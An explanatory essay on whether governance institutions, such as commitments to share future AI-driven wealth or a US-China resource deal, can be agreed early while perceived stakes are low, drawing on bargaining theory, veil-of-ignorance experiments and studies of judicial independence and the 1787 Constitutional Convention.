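# Can governance institutions be designed now to secure long-term outcomes while the stakes are still low?

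## What does it mean to build institutions while the stakes are low?

Building institutions while the stakes are low means setting rules before much depends on them and before anyone can tell who will benefit from them. Business partners do this when they write down how they would divide the firm if they quarrelled, as do the drafters of a constitution when they fix the powers of an office that nobody yet holds. Some writers on the long-term future, most of them concerned with artificial intelligence (AI), want governments and firms to do the same for a future in which wealth and power could be far greater than they are now.

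In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that governments and firms establish "today, when the stakes are relatively low" whatever principles and mechanisms they will need later. For example, he suggested that it may be possible now to set up collective commitments to redistribute future wealth.

He gave three grounds, without elaborating on them. The first is temporal discounting. People give less weight to costs that are further off, so a promise to pay in thirty years feels cheap. The second is diminishing marginal utility. Each extra unit of wealth does its owner less good than the one before, so someone immensely rich loses little that matters by giving up a share. The third is uncertainty about who will have the wealth, which means no party can tell whether it would end up paying or receiving.

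Dafoe hedged all this with an early "ideally", and he described the section it appears in, on ideal governance, as the least developed part of the agenda. But the idea follows from a claim he had just made, that present and future governance problems overlap extensively. They differ mainly in whose interests count, how far the parties must compete militarily and economically, and the stakes. If he is right, some of the work people do on good rules for today's AI firms will carry over to later problems.

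The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar case four years earlier in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wanted the projects that might build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in general ability, to collaborate. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, says he favored starting soon because nobody yet knows who will benefit more from collaborating. As one project gets closer to building superintelligence, he argued, it becomes harder to persuade its owners that sharing the benefits with everyone else is in their own interest.

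However, he thought a formal worldwide collaboration would be hard to establish before many people took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and that it might speed up the technology's development, which could be dangerous. So for the time being he settled for a moral norm, which he named the common good principle, under which developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals. He stated it early so that it would have longer to become entrenched. He expected responsible individuals and organisations to adopt it voluntarily at first, and legislators and diplomats to take it up later. He accepted that specific, verifiable requirements would eventually have to replace such a vague formulation.

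### Rules, principles and mechanisms

For this proposal, an institution is a lasting set of rules about who may decide or own what, whether or not an organisation runs it. The economist Douglass North's *Economic Performance through Time* (1993) distinguishes institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations such as parties, firms and universities, which are the players. North counts informal norms and conventions among the rules, along with laws and constitutions. By this definition, the common good principle could become an institution without an organisation to run it if enough developers came to treat it as binding. Setting up an agency, however, might not create any rule that people follow.

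Dafoe sometimes counts norms as institutions and sometimes reserves the word for bodies like the World Trade Organization, whose staff can clarify ambiguous cases, verify compliance and sometimes enforce it. His account of how states come to cooperate is useful under either definition. States often begin with norms, move to weak treaties between two states or within a region, and only then consolidate the arrangement in a standing body. Norms can arise without anyone's explicit consent, but they tend to be crude. Treaties specify more but take more cooperation to reach, so the arrangements that are easiest to obtain early also specify the least.

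A principle states what the rules should achieve, and a mechanism is the procedure meant to achieve it. Dafoe's examples of mechanisms are elections, independent courts, federalism, and rules about who may make which decision by what vote. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which Dafoe cites for his wealth example, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) defend the principle that people who bear a risk should share in the gains. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear her share of the risk. A mechanism would have to specify who pays her, from which revenues and starting when, and who checks that the money arrives. Parties can agree on the principle while disagreeing about all of these details, so early agreement on a principle is weak evidence that they have founded an institution.

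Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. The familiar kind is formal, such as a constitution that can be amended only by a large majority. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs criticize courts and academics for looking almost exclusively at this kind, although politicians also entrench themselves and their policies by functional means. For example, Parliament could abolish a state pension by a simple majority, but its members would risk losing pensioners' votes. Bostrom hopes the common good principle will become entrenched, which would have to happen functionally because no amendment procedure protects a norm.

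### Which stakes are low?

"Low stakes" in Dafoe's sentence can only mean low *perceived* stakes, or what the parties believe they could gain or lose under a rule. The eventual stakes, meaning what the rule will decide, must be high, or nobody would need to build institutions early.

Figures from Bostrom and colleagues can be used to illustrate how much the stakes of a single rule could grow. They put world output in 2017 at $81 trillion. A rule that shared 5 per cent of it equally among 7.6 billion people would have given each person a little over $500 a year. If output had been $6 quadrillion, about 75 times as much, the same rule would have given each person roughly $40,000 a year, and somebody would have had to hand over $300 trillion a year to fund it.

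These writers think such growth could come from an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast technological change in which AI systems do the research, including research on AI. Early systems help to build better ones, which then do the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, puts the likely pace at a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

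Power is at stake as well as money. Bostrom and colleagues describe scenarios in which the first developer of superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all other actors. In these scenarios, the future depends wholly on how that developer uses its lead. This is the worst case for an early agreement, because nobody can compel the party with the largest obligations to meet them.

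A separate argument for starting early is that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligent help might not shorten the process by much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats these time lags as one reason to begin now and uncertainty about who will win as another. A government could start drafting now because of the time lags even if it thought low stakes did nothing to make agreement easier.

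### Adoption and survival

Suppose two prospectors, Ruth and Walter, hold neighbouring claims. Before either has dug, they agree that whoever strikes gold will give the other a third of it. Each might be the unlucky one, so they both sign readily. A month later Walter hits a rich vein and Ruth has found only gravel, so the agreement now costs him a fortune.

Whether he pays depends on things the signing did not change. A court may or may not be within reach. He may need Ruth's water to wash his ore, or he may have his own. Other miners might refuse to deal with a man who cheated his neighbour, but that would put little pressure on him if he had grown rich enough not to need them.

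Powerful parties must adopt an early institution, and it must still bind them after they learn what they have to give up under it. Dafoe asks for both, in different terms. He wants proposals that suit the incentives of powerful stakeholders, and he wants the resulting arrangement to be politically stable.

A charter passes the test of adoption only if the powerful endorse it. North observed that those with the bargaining power to create formal rules generally create them to serve their own interests, so the test gets harder as the proposed body gets stronger. Dafoe lists four possible international agencies for AI, from weakest to strongest. The first would set safety standards, and he thinks it feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would also rule on violations and authorise sanctions, and the third could enforce cooperation itself. The fourth would hold a monopoly on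 developing the technology, outside the control of the great powers. Dafoe asks what could ever bring great powers to give up as much as the stronger models require, and he leaves the question open.

Levinson's *Parchment and Politics* (2011) takes up an older puzzle in constitutional law about why the powerful would ever defer to rules that stand in their way. He imagines a popular president who believes, as most of the country does, that a war is vital, and who finds that the constitution limits how he may conduct it. Judges have no soldiers, so the courts can stop him only if he chooses to listen to them. James Madison, the principal designer of the United States constitution, feared that written limits would be mere "parchment barriers", so he relied instead on the structure of government, meaning who holds which power. Levinson objects that Madison never explained why a determined majority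 would find the structure any harder to override than the written limits. Yet presidents and majorities have broken constitutional rules only sometimes, under dire circumstances, rather than whenever the rules were inconvenient, so the survival of these rules needs explaining as much as their failure does.

A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 28* expected the common good principle to pass the first of these tests and fail the second. Everyone would favour it before superintelligence was complete, but a party that had gained an advantage would be unlikely to share, especially with its rivals. The participant saw hope only in collaboration that started so early and was so closely intertwined that nobody could cheat. The participant argued from a general view of human nature and gave no examples, so the argument is weak as a forecast, but it is hard to fault as a description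 of what a principle alone leaves unsolved.

### The trouble with foresight

Suppose that on the evening of the signing, a surveyor tells both prospectors that a vein worth millions runs under one of their claims. The stakes are then high before anyone has dug. Ruth and Walter may still agree, since neither knows whose claim has the vein, but they will haggle over the fraction and ask what would make the other one pay. If the surveyor adds that the vein is probably on Walter's side, Walter will want better terms or no deal.

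Suppose instead that neither of them expects more than a few dollars' worth of gold dust. They sign the agreement without reading it carefully. When they find the vein, Walter can object, with some justification, that he never meant to promise away a fortune.

The full-scale proposal has the same difficulty. Parties who foresee the later stakes already face high stakes today, while those who don't can agree easily but may repudiate the agreement once they understand what they signed. Dafoe's conjectures about when states will cooperate on AI show this tension. He thinks cooperation is more likely when the parties perceive great risks in failing to agree or great gains in agreeing, which requires them to see what is coming. He also thinks it is more likely when a party has little to fear from the other side's cheating, for instance because near-future technology will predictably not be transformative.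 He judged that AI could do well on the first condition, because of perceived shared danger, but did badly on the second.

Only one of Dafoe's three grounds, however, depends on parties not seeing the stakes clearly. Discounting makes a distant cost feel small, so it stops working when the cost arrives. Diminishing marginal utility and uncertainty about the winner can both move a party that understands the stakes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the most recent restatement of the case, relies on these two. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Its central example is a deal between the United States and China to divide future resources while each is unsure which would otherwise dominate. Neither thinks the stakes are low, but a guaranteed share can be worth more to a cautious power than a gamble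 on everything. This version of the case keeps the uncertainty in Dafoe's formulation without requiring that the stakes seem low, so the deal can be proposed to well-informed parties.

That version makes the adoption test easier to pass but does nothing to help the agreement survive. Forethought concedes that a side confident it could take most of the resources by defecting would have a strong self-interested reason to do so, and that the usual deterrents of lost reputation and sanctions would mean little to a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. An agreement can also fail without anyone cheating. Bostrom and colleagues warn that existing agreements "might fray" when change is fast enough, because circumstances no longer match what the drafters had in mind.

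A middle case is a party that understands the stakes but thinks they are very unlikely to materialise. Bostrom had this in mind when he suggested that firms promise to give away any profits above some enormous ceiling, an idea that others later developed as the Windfall Clause. A board could read such a promise carefully, decide that the firm had a negligible chance of reaching the ceiling, and sign at almost no expected cost. If the profits did come in, the board could not plead ignorance, but it would still have a strong financial reason to look for a way out.

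## Why might agreement be easier before anyone knows who will win?

Dafoe listed discounting, diminishing marginal utility and uncertainty about the winner together. These reasons work in different ways, and discounting is the weakest.

At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a promise to pay $1 million in thirty years feels like a promise to pay about $231,000 today. But the recipient discounts the money too, and so has less reason to seek the promise or offer anything in exchange. Discounting makes agreement easier only if the payer discounts more steeply than the recipient, or gets something at once, such as good publicity. The payment also has to be far off, because at the same rate a windfall expected in five years loses only 22 per cent of its value. Bostrom and colleagues add that people who expect AI to extend their lives enormously may discount the far future less, because they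 think they might be there to enjoy it.

Diminishing marginal utility can help both before and after somebody wins. Afterwards, a winner gives up little of value to itself by sharing. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its GDP would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. It might not matter much then whether the state gave 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, as long as it gave something. Beforehand, diminishing marginal utility makes the parties dislike gambling, because the second half of a fortune is worth less to them than the first. Both effects assume that the parties want wealth for what it can buy and would eventually run out of things they badly wanted.

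Uncertainty about who will win makes agreement easier only among people who dislike risk. They dislike it because each additional unit of wealth is worth less to them than the last (diminishing marginal utility). A deal that replaces a gamble with a guaranteed amount therefore appeals to them for the same reason that insuring their houses does. Someone who values every unit of wealth equally doesn't care whether she gets 5,000 units for certain or a coin flip for 10,000, so she gains nothing from such a deal.

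### Real and imagined veils

Economists applied a version of this argument to constitutions long before anyone applied it to AI. In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) consider a selfish person deciding which voting rule her community should adopt. If the group needs nearly everyone's consent to act, it will seldom harm her, but bargaining will take a long time. If a few people can act for everyone, decisions will be quick but will often harm her. She picks the rule that minimises the combined burden of harm and bargaining. She doesn't know which questions will come up under the rule, or whether she will be in the majority on them, so she has a selfish reason to care how it treats people who lose a vote.

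In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) used the term "veil of uncertainty" for the condition in which people choose rules without knowing how those rules will affect their own position. They argued that this uncertainty grows as a rule becomes more general and more permanent. Someone voting on next year's land tax knows whether she owns land, but if she is choosing how her country will set taxes for the next fifty years, she can't be sure whether she or her children will be rich.

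The economist John Harsanyi (1955) and the philosopher John Rawls (1971) described a different, purely hypothetical veil. Both asked what people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Harsanyi argued that people who maximise expected utility would choose the arrangement with the largest weighted sum of individual utilities. Rawls thought they would be more cautious and choose the arrangement in which the worst-off do best. A billionaire can carry out either thought experiment at any time, but nothing obliges him to act on the result.

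The real veil hides much less, because the parties know who they are and what they own and have some idea of their odds, and they use all of this information. Forethought's 2026 paper on agreements before AGI accepts that its parties' veil would be only partial. It suggests that deals will come closer to Harsanyi's welfare-maximising arrangement when the parties are more equally ignorant, and that bargaining power will decide more of the terms once they know their positions.

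A partial veil also protects only the people behind it. The US and China might agree to divide the future between themselves and leave nothing for anyone else, since neither of their negotiators has any chance of ending up in another country's position.

### Insurance against losing

Bostrom and colleagues base their case on the real veil of ignorance. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, and most actors are risk-averse about wealth. They conclude that it would be in most actors' interest to have an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains. They think the same is true of power, because most people would rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than take a 10 per cent chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of having none.

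An investor may not be able to insure herself by owning a little of everything. She can't buy shares in a startup that is operating in secret, and a country committed to one industry can't quickly move into another. By the time she notices that a new kind of asset is rising, she may have missed much of the growth. Even a perfectly diversified fortune could fall behind that of a newcomer who made one enormous bet and won. A scheme that everyone agrees to in advance could cover losses that private diversification can't.

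However, mutual insurance suits people who face similar risks, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that some places are less likely than others to produce superintelligence. A poor country with no AI industry would almost always collect from the scheme and almost never pay, while a leading developer has a fair chance of paying. Leading developers therefore have a reason to insure one another, but they would need a different reason to include everyone else, such as the principle that people who bear a risk deserve a share of the gains.

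### A model of two great powers

In an appendix to the Forethought paper, Fin Moorhouse works through the argument for two parties with comparable chances. In his example, the US and China each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Both governments agree that the US would win with probability p. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

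Winning therefore has a utility of 4, the logarithm of 10,000, and losing has a utility of 0, the logarithm of 1. The gamble has an expected utility of 4p for the US and 4(1 − p) for China. A party's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount it values as much as the gamble. This is 10^(4p) for the US, since the logarithm of that amount is 4p, and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China.

A deal would divide 10,000 units. The surplus is what remains after each side receives just enough to prefer the deal to the race:

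surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each government would take anything over 100 units rather than flip a coin for 10,000. An equal split gives each of them 5,000, fifty times that minimum. As the odds move towards one side, the favourite demands more and the surplus shrinks:

| US chance of winning | US minimum | China's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
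| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An equal split suits the US as long as 10^(4p) is no more than 5,000, which means p can be at most about 0.92. By symmetry, it suits China as long as p is at least about 0.08. Outside that range, the favourite would rather race than accept half. A deal is still possible when p is 0.99, but the US would want at least 91 per cent of everything.

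Moorhouse also argues that waiting shrinks the surplus on average. If both governments reason well from the same evidence, today's p is their best guess of tomorrow's, so they expect it to change but can't predict the direction. Suppose the US has a 0.90 chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 0.85 or 0.95. The move to 0.85 would add about 1,470 units to the surplus, and the move to 0.95 would remove about 2,330. The surplus falls faster as the odds approach certainty, so the possible loss from waiting always outweighs the possible gain.

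A deal signed next year would still divide 10,000 units, but the delay narrows the margin by which the two sides prefer a deal to a race, and it leaves them unsure what terms they will get. If they would share the surplus equally whenever they signed, the US would rather wait, because it would get 6,989 units today but would value the prospect of next year's deal at about 7,141. China would get 3,011 units today and would value next year's deal at only about 2,630, so it could add 200 units to its offer and leave both sides better off than if they waited. Moorhouse reaches the same conclusion in general terms, arguing that the favourite has a reason to hold out and that the underdog can offer it enough to sign now and still gain.

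### How much depends on the assumptions?

How much both sides gain from an early agreement depends heavily on how the winner would treat the loser. If a relatively benign winner would leave the loser with 1,000 units instead of 1, each side would demand about 3,160 units at even odds, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to about 3,700. An equal split would suit both sides only when p was between 0.3 and 0.7. Parties who expect a rival to treat them decently have less reason to bind it in advance.

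Moorhouse also assumes that the two governments agree on the odds. Rivals often don't, since each may trust its own engineers more. Suppose the US puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and China puts its own at 0.6, which can't both be right. With logarithmic utility, the US would demand about 631 units and China about 251, leaving more than 9,000 to divide. A deal would still be possible if each were 92 per cent sure of winning. But if each valued every unit equally, the US would demand 7,000 units and China 6,000, which is 3,000 more than there are.

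Whether overconfidence prevents a deal depends on how quickly the parties' marginal utility diminishes, and assuming logarithmic utility favors a deal. That assumption may fit a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and prosperous, but it fits poorly for a movement that wants to spread its way of life to as many planets as possible and cares about the last planet as much as the first.

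A deal could still appeal to such a party in two cases. The first is when the other side is cautious. At even odds, a party that valued every unit equally would demand about 5,000 units and a cautious rival only 100, which leaves nearly half the total to bargain over. Moorhouse gives a smaller example, in which Annie and Bob will each end up with either 100 units or 10. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob does. Bob promises to pay her 30 if they end up rich, she promises to pay him 8 if they don't, and both prefer this to no deal.

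A deal can also become possible if the race itself is dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a smaller share of a world that safely reaches abundance could be worth more than what a state should expect to get by competing. For example, if both of the overconfident governments above valued every unit equally but believed that racing had at least a 23 per cent chance of leaving them with nothing, their demands would fall to 10,000 units or less and a deal would become possible. This argument depends on shared danger, so it would hold even if everyone knew who would win, as long as the winner feared the race enough.

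### Parties who would rather gamble

Some parties care more about being first than about being rich. If the US cares only about ranking above China, and China only about ranking above the US, no division of resources can improve both countries' positions, and an equal split gives neither what it wants.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, distinguishes two motives that can look from outside like a desire for supremacy for its own sake, which no division of gains could satisfy. A state may fear that a rival will use a larger share to coerce it later, or it may simply want more for itself. Fear of coercion blocks an agreement only if the states can't divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them. Fearon found little evidence of this fear in the trade disputes that other scholars had used to illustrate it, where governments seemed to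 be engaged in ordinary bargaining for advantage.

The people who negotiate may also have different incentives from the people they represent. Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), notes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. The founder of an AI firm could be in a similar position. If her firm wins the race, she becomes one of the most powerful people in history. If it loses, she is still wealthy, but her country may have lost its independence. She might therefore reject a deal that nearly all her compatriots would accept. Involving more people in the decision would help, but not if the public also wanted to win.

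Private information makes agreement harder even when everyone is cautious. A government that has made a secret breakthrough may be unable to prove it without giving it away, and a government that hasn't made one can gain by pretending it has. *Rationalist explanations for war* treats this as one of the main reasons states fight wars that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

An offer to share can suggest that the side making it expects to lose. Insurers face a similar problem, because the homeowners who most want fire cover may be those who know of a danger the insurer doesn't. If Washington offered an equal split, Beijing might infer that American laboratories were behind and ask for more. Washington could foresee this and decide not to make the offer. This is another reason to start early, because an offer reveals little while the laboratories have few secrets that bear on who will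 win.

### Bargaining over something that lasts

Even when both sides would prefer many possible deals to no deal, they still have to agree on one. Fearon (1998) argues that this becomes harder the longer they expect the agreement to last.

In his model, two states choose between two deals and must then keep the one they choose. Each would accept either deal rather than have none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out for the deal it prefers, and both go without the benefits of an agreement until one gives in. The state that outlasts the other gets better terms for as long as the agreement runs. If that is a long time and the states care about the future, those terms are worth a lot and another month's delay seems a small loss, so both hold out longer.

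In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and both leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest pattern of bargaining the model allows, they have about a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. If they discounted the future by only 1 per cent a year, the average wait under the same formula would be ten years.

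This makes discounting look even less helpful to Dafoe's case. Impatient parties agree sooner, but they are harder to hold to their promises because they care less about later retaliation. Fearon adds that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they don't expect to be enforceable, although they may still sign something vague for political purposes. Quick agreement to an early charter could therefore mean either that the signatories like its terms or that they don't expect to have to follow them.

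Fearon's main historical case is the arms race of the early Cold War. The US and the Soviet Union both expected to deal with each other for decades, which according to earlier theories should have helped them cooperate. Inspections were a difficulty, but he argues that disagreement over terms was a greater one. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the US bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished." Dulles was behaving much like the favourite in Moorhouse's model, who has a reason to wait. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came only in 1967, when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. Governments usually agree much faster on short-lived arrangements, such as a joint effort to steady a currency.

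Fearon acknowledges a gap in the theory. Real negotiators can usually propose compromises, and in standard models they agree at once if they can do this and know each other's position. If they don't know each other's position, long standoffs are possible but not inevitable. Fearon also expects parties to hold out less when several are negotiating, because the others might go ahead without the one causing the delay. His historical comparisons are rough because he had no precise way to measure how much governments discount the future.

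Fearon's claim seems to contradict Brennan and Buchanan, who thought that permanence made rules easier to agree on, but the two accounts differ in what the parties know. The states in Fearon's model know which deal favours them, so a longer agreement gives them more to fight over. A citizen choosing tax procedures for the next fifty years may have no idea which procedure will favour her, partly because the period is so long.

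The proposed deal between the US and China is much closer to Fearon's case. At even odds, any division that gives each side between 1 and 99 per cent is better for both than racing. But even though neither government knows who would win the race, each knows it would rather have 60 per cent than 40. The surplus of 9,800 units makes the deal worth having, but it also means each side has a lot to gain by holding out for a larger share.

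They could avoid some of this by writing the rule in terms of roles instead of names, as Ruth and Walter did for whoever struck gold. Suppose the US and China negotiated only over what fraction the winner would keep. With even odds and logarithmic utility, each would want the winner to keep half, since each would be as likely to give up a share as to receive one. They would then have nothing to haggle over. If the US had a 70 per cent chance of winning, it would want the winner to keep 70 per cent, while China would want only 30 per cent.

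The objections leave a narrower claim than Dafoe's. Uncertainty makes it easier to agree on rules for whoever ends up holding a position, provided the parties are cautious and think their chances are roughly equal. It helps less with dividing a known total between named parties, and that help fades as soon as one of them starts to pull ahead, which could be long before anyone has won.

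## Do people choose fairer rules when they do not know their own position?

In theory, cautious people who can't tell how a rule will affect them have a selfish reason to protect whoever does worst under it. To test whether they do, researchers have to compare people who choose a rule without knowing their position with people who know theirs. The best-known early experiments did not make this comparison.

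### Choosing without knowing

In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer reported 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In most of them, a group of five chose a principle for distributing income among its members, who then drew their incomes at random. The group could choose to maximise the lowest income, as Rawls recommended, or the average income, which was close to Harsanyi's answer. It could also choose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. If the group did not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

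Most groups had to agree unanimously, and they did so more easily than the philosophers had. All 76 groups that could talk without a time limit reached agreement. The only groups that failed to agree were seven Polish ones that had to vote after five minutes. Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, 78 per cent chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose the highest average alone, and one chose the highest minimum. In their discussions, the students wanted to prevent destitution without removing the incentive to work or capping what they might earn if they did well.

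People who don't know their position can agree on a rule, and groups in three countries agreed on much the same one. But the students might have favoured a guaranteed minimum anyway, since no group was asked to choose a rule knowing its members' positions. Discussion also raised support for the guaranteed minimum, while students who had the rule imposed on them without discussion barely changed their rankings.

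*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that made the missing comparison. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus of up to £1.50, and some members' fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the members with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by working in the richest ones. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others found out afterwards. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were human.

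The table gives odds ratios, so a ratio of 2 in the third column means the veil doubled the odds that a participant chose to help the worst-off. The last column covers only participants whose principle had helped them and who then moved to a field where it would not help them.

| Study | Participants | Veil's effect on choosing to help the worst-off | Veil's effect on keeping the same principle |
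|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2. Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3. Live game | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4. Other members known to be bots | 253 | 4.5 | No clear effect |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The first study's estimate was 9.3, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. The second and third studies are more reliable because they were much larger. If half the people who knew their position would have helped the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of those who did not know their position would have done so.

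### Insurance or fairness?

The economic case for early agreement assumes that people behind the veil choose fairer rules to insure themselves against ending up badly off. Weidinger and colleagues think that fairness mattered more. In their first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. These figures probably overstate the gap, because participants explained their choices afterwards, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally call it fair.

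The fifth study is better evidence that insurance doesn't fully explain the veil's effect. Participants saw charts of what each principle would do for every field, but no description of the principle in words. The charts should have been enough for someone who only wanted to insure herself, yet the veil had no clear effect. With 235 participants, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. In the fourth study, though, some participants were probably protecting themselves, because they still favoured the worst-off position when they knew that the other members were bots, which couldn't benefit from fairness.

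If a concern for fairness explains much of the result, it may not apply to rival governments, which could be cautious without feeling that they owe each other anything. The experiments also differ on which rule people prefer. In the online surveys in *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work*, people favoured making the worst-off as well off as possible, though not for the reasons that Rawls or Harsanyi gave. Their choices seemed to depend partly on a dislike of losses and on how lucky they thought they were. *Decisions behind the veil* found wide support for maximising total welfare and for fair equality of opportunity, with total welfare taking priority. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and neither was the guaranteed minimum that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students strongly favoured. Negotiators who were equally ignorant of their prospects could therefore still disagree about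 what to sign.

People who know their position aren't always selfish, so a veil of ignorance may have less selfishness to correct. In *Self-interest, positional concerns and distributional considerations in healthcare preferences*, Daniel, van Exel and Chorus (2023) asked people in Britain and America to choose between ways of allocating waiting times for treatment of an imaginary disease. Even when respondents knew how long they would wait, they gave more weight to how waiting times were spread across all patients than to their own wait. However, because the disease was imaginary, they gave up nothing by being generous.

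### After people learn their positions

In 28 of their experiments, Frohlich and Oppenheimer had groups of students work for pay under a rule for distributing income. Eighteen groups had chosen their own rule before they knew what the work would be, and the experimenters imposed a guaranteed minimum on the other ten. The students corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons and earned money for each mistake they found. After each of three rounds, high earners paid a tax that brought low earners up to the guaranteed minimum.

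Support for the guaranteed minimum hardly changed. Of 105 students who worked under it, 68 ranked it first before the work began and 66 did so at the end. Those who had paid the tax were as satisfied with the rule at the end as at the start.

But the students hadn't paid much under the rule. The experimenters set a minimum income equivalent to $9,900 a year, or about $1.19 a round at the experiment's rates of pay. A student who found ten mistakes earned $13. Support also held up in groups that had no say in the rule, so it can't have depended on the students having chosen the rule before they knew their own positions.

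Students who received transfers seemed to work harder when their group had chosen its own principle. Their corrections rose from 3.7 in the first round to 5.4 in the last, while recipients in the other groups stayed at about three. Taxpayers did about equally well in both kinds of group. Choosing the rule seems to have motivated the people who gained from it more than the people who paid for it, but an early institution would depend most on the people who pay.

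Weidinger and colleagues tested more directly whether participants stayed loyal to their principles. After the harvest, they randomly assigned participants to new fields and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst-off, had benefited from it, and then moved to a rich field. In this group, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with only 30 per cent of those who had known their position.

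That comparison probably overstates the veil's effect. The participants who knew their position and chose to help poor fields were in poor fields themselves, so many had probably chosen out of self-interest and never believed in the principle. And a third of those who chose behind the veil gave up the principle once it stopped helping them, although the extra round was only hypothetical.

Nor did the veil make people more likely to keep to whatever principle they had chosen. Among participants who had wanted to maximise the total harvest and then moved to a poor field, 29 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, about the same as the 33 per cent of those who had known their position. If this pattern holds elsewhere, not knowing their position when they sign will help signatories keep to a rule they thought was fair, but will do little for one they adopted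 because it was efficient.

### Courts as insurance for politicians

Politicians face a real version of this choice when they decide how independent to make the courts. Independent judges can overrule the party in power, but they could also protect that party's members and laws after it loses an election. A party that may lose the next election therefore has more reason to want them than one that expects to govern indefinitely. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg (2003) used this insurance theory to explain why new democracies had created strong constitutional courts. Across eighteen countries, constitutional courts tended to be more independent and powerful where politics was divided or deadlocked when they were designed.

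Hanssen (2004), in *Is There a Politically Optimal Level of Judicial Independence?*, tested a related idea on the American states. Independent courts make it harder for a later government to undo today's policies, but their judges may also make their own policy, so incumbents have to weigh making their policies last against keeping control over policy. Hanssen found that the states where the parties compete most closely have the arrangements that do most to make judges independent, as the insurance theory predicts.

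However, close competition may not be the cause. States seldom change how judges keep their posts, partly because doing so often requires a constitutional amendment, and much of the pressure for past changes came from outside groups such as the American Bar Association. A close election also gives a party no reason to strengthen independent judges if it expects them to side with its opponents. In the same American data, once ideology is taken into account, tighter competition may even lead politicians to prefer less independent courts.

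The insurance theory also doesn't require anyone to become impartial. A party may strengthen the courts only to preserve the laws it has just passed. Those courts may later protect its opponents when they lose, but counting on this would be risky, because the party chose the arrangement to protect its own laws.

### Self-interest at Philadelphia

The delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention were writing rules for a whole country and an indefinite period, which should have made it hard for them to predict which rules would benefit them. The historian Charles Beard argued in 1913 that they still served their own economic interests. Most scholars had rejected his account by the 1960s, but two economists later partly revived it.

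*Economic Interests and the American Constitution* (McGuire and Ohsfeldt, 1984) was the first rigorous statistical test of Beard's claim that delegates voted in line with their economic interests, and it broadly supported him. *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (McGuire and Ohsfeldt, 1986) examined the issues separately, with at most 53 votes on each. Delegates who owned slaves, or represented people who did, were more likely to oppose measures that favoured a national form of government.

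The convention recorded votes by state, so researchers have to infer how each delegate voted from diaries, speeches and other records. For years they relied on the same 16 roll calls. Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, went back to the primary sources for these votes and left out delegates who had been absent. They found that personal interests still mattered, but that constituents' interests mattered less than earlier work had claimed.

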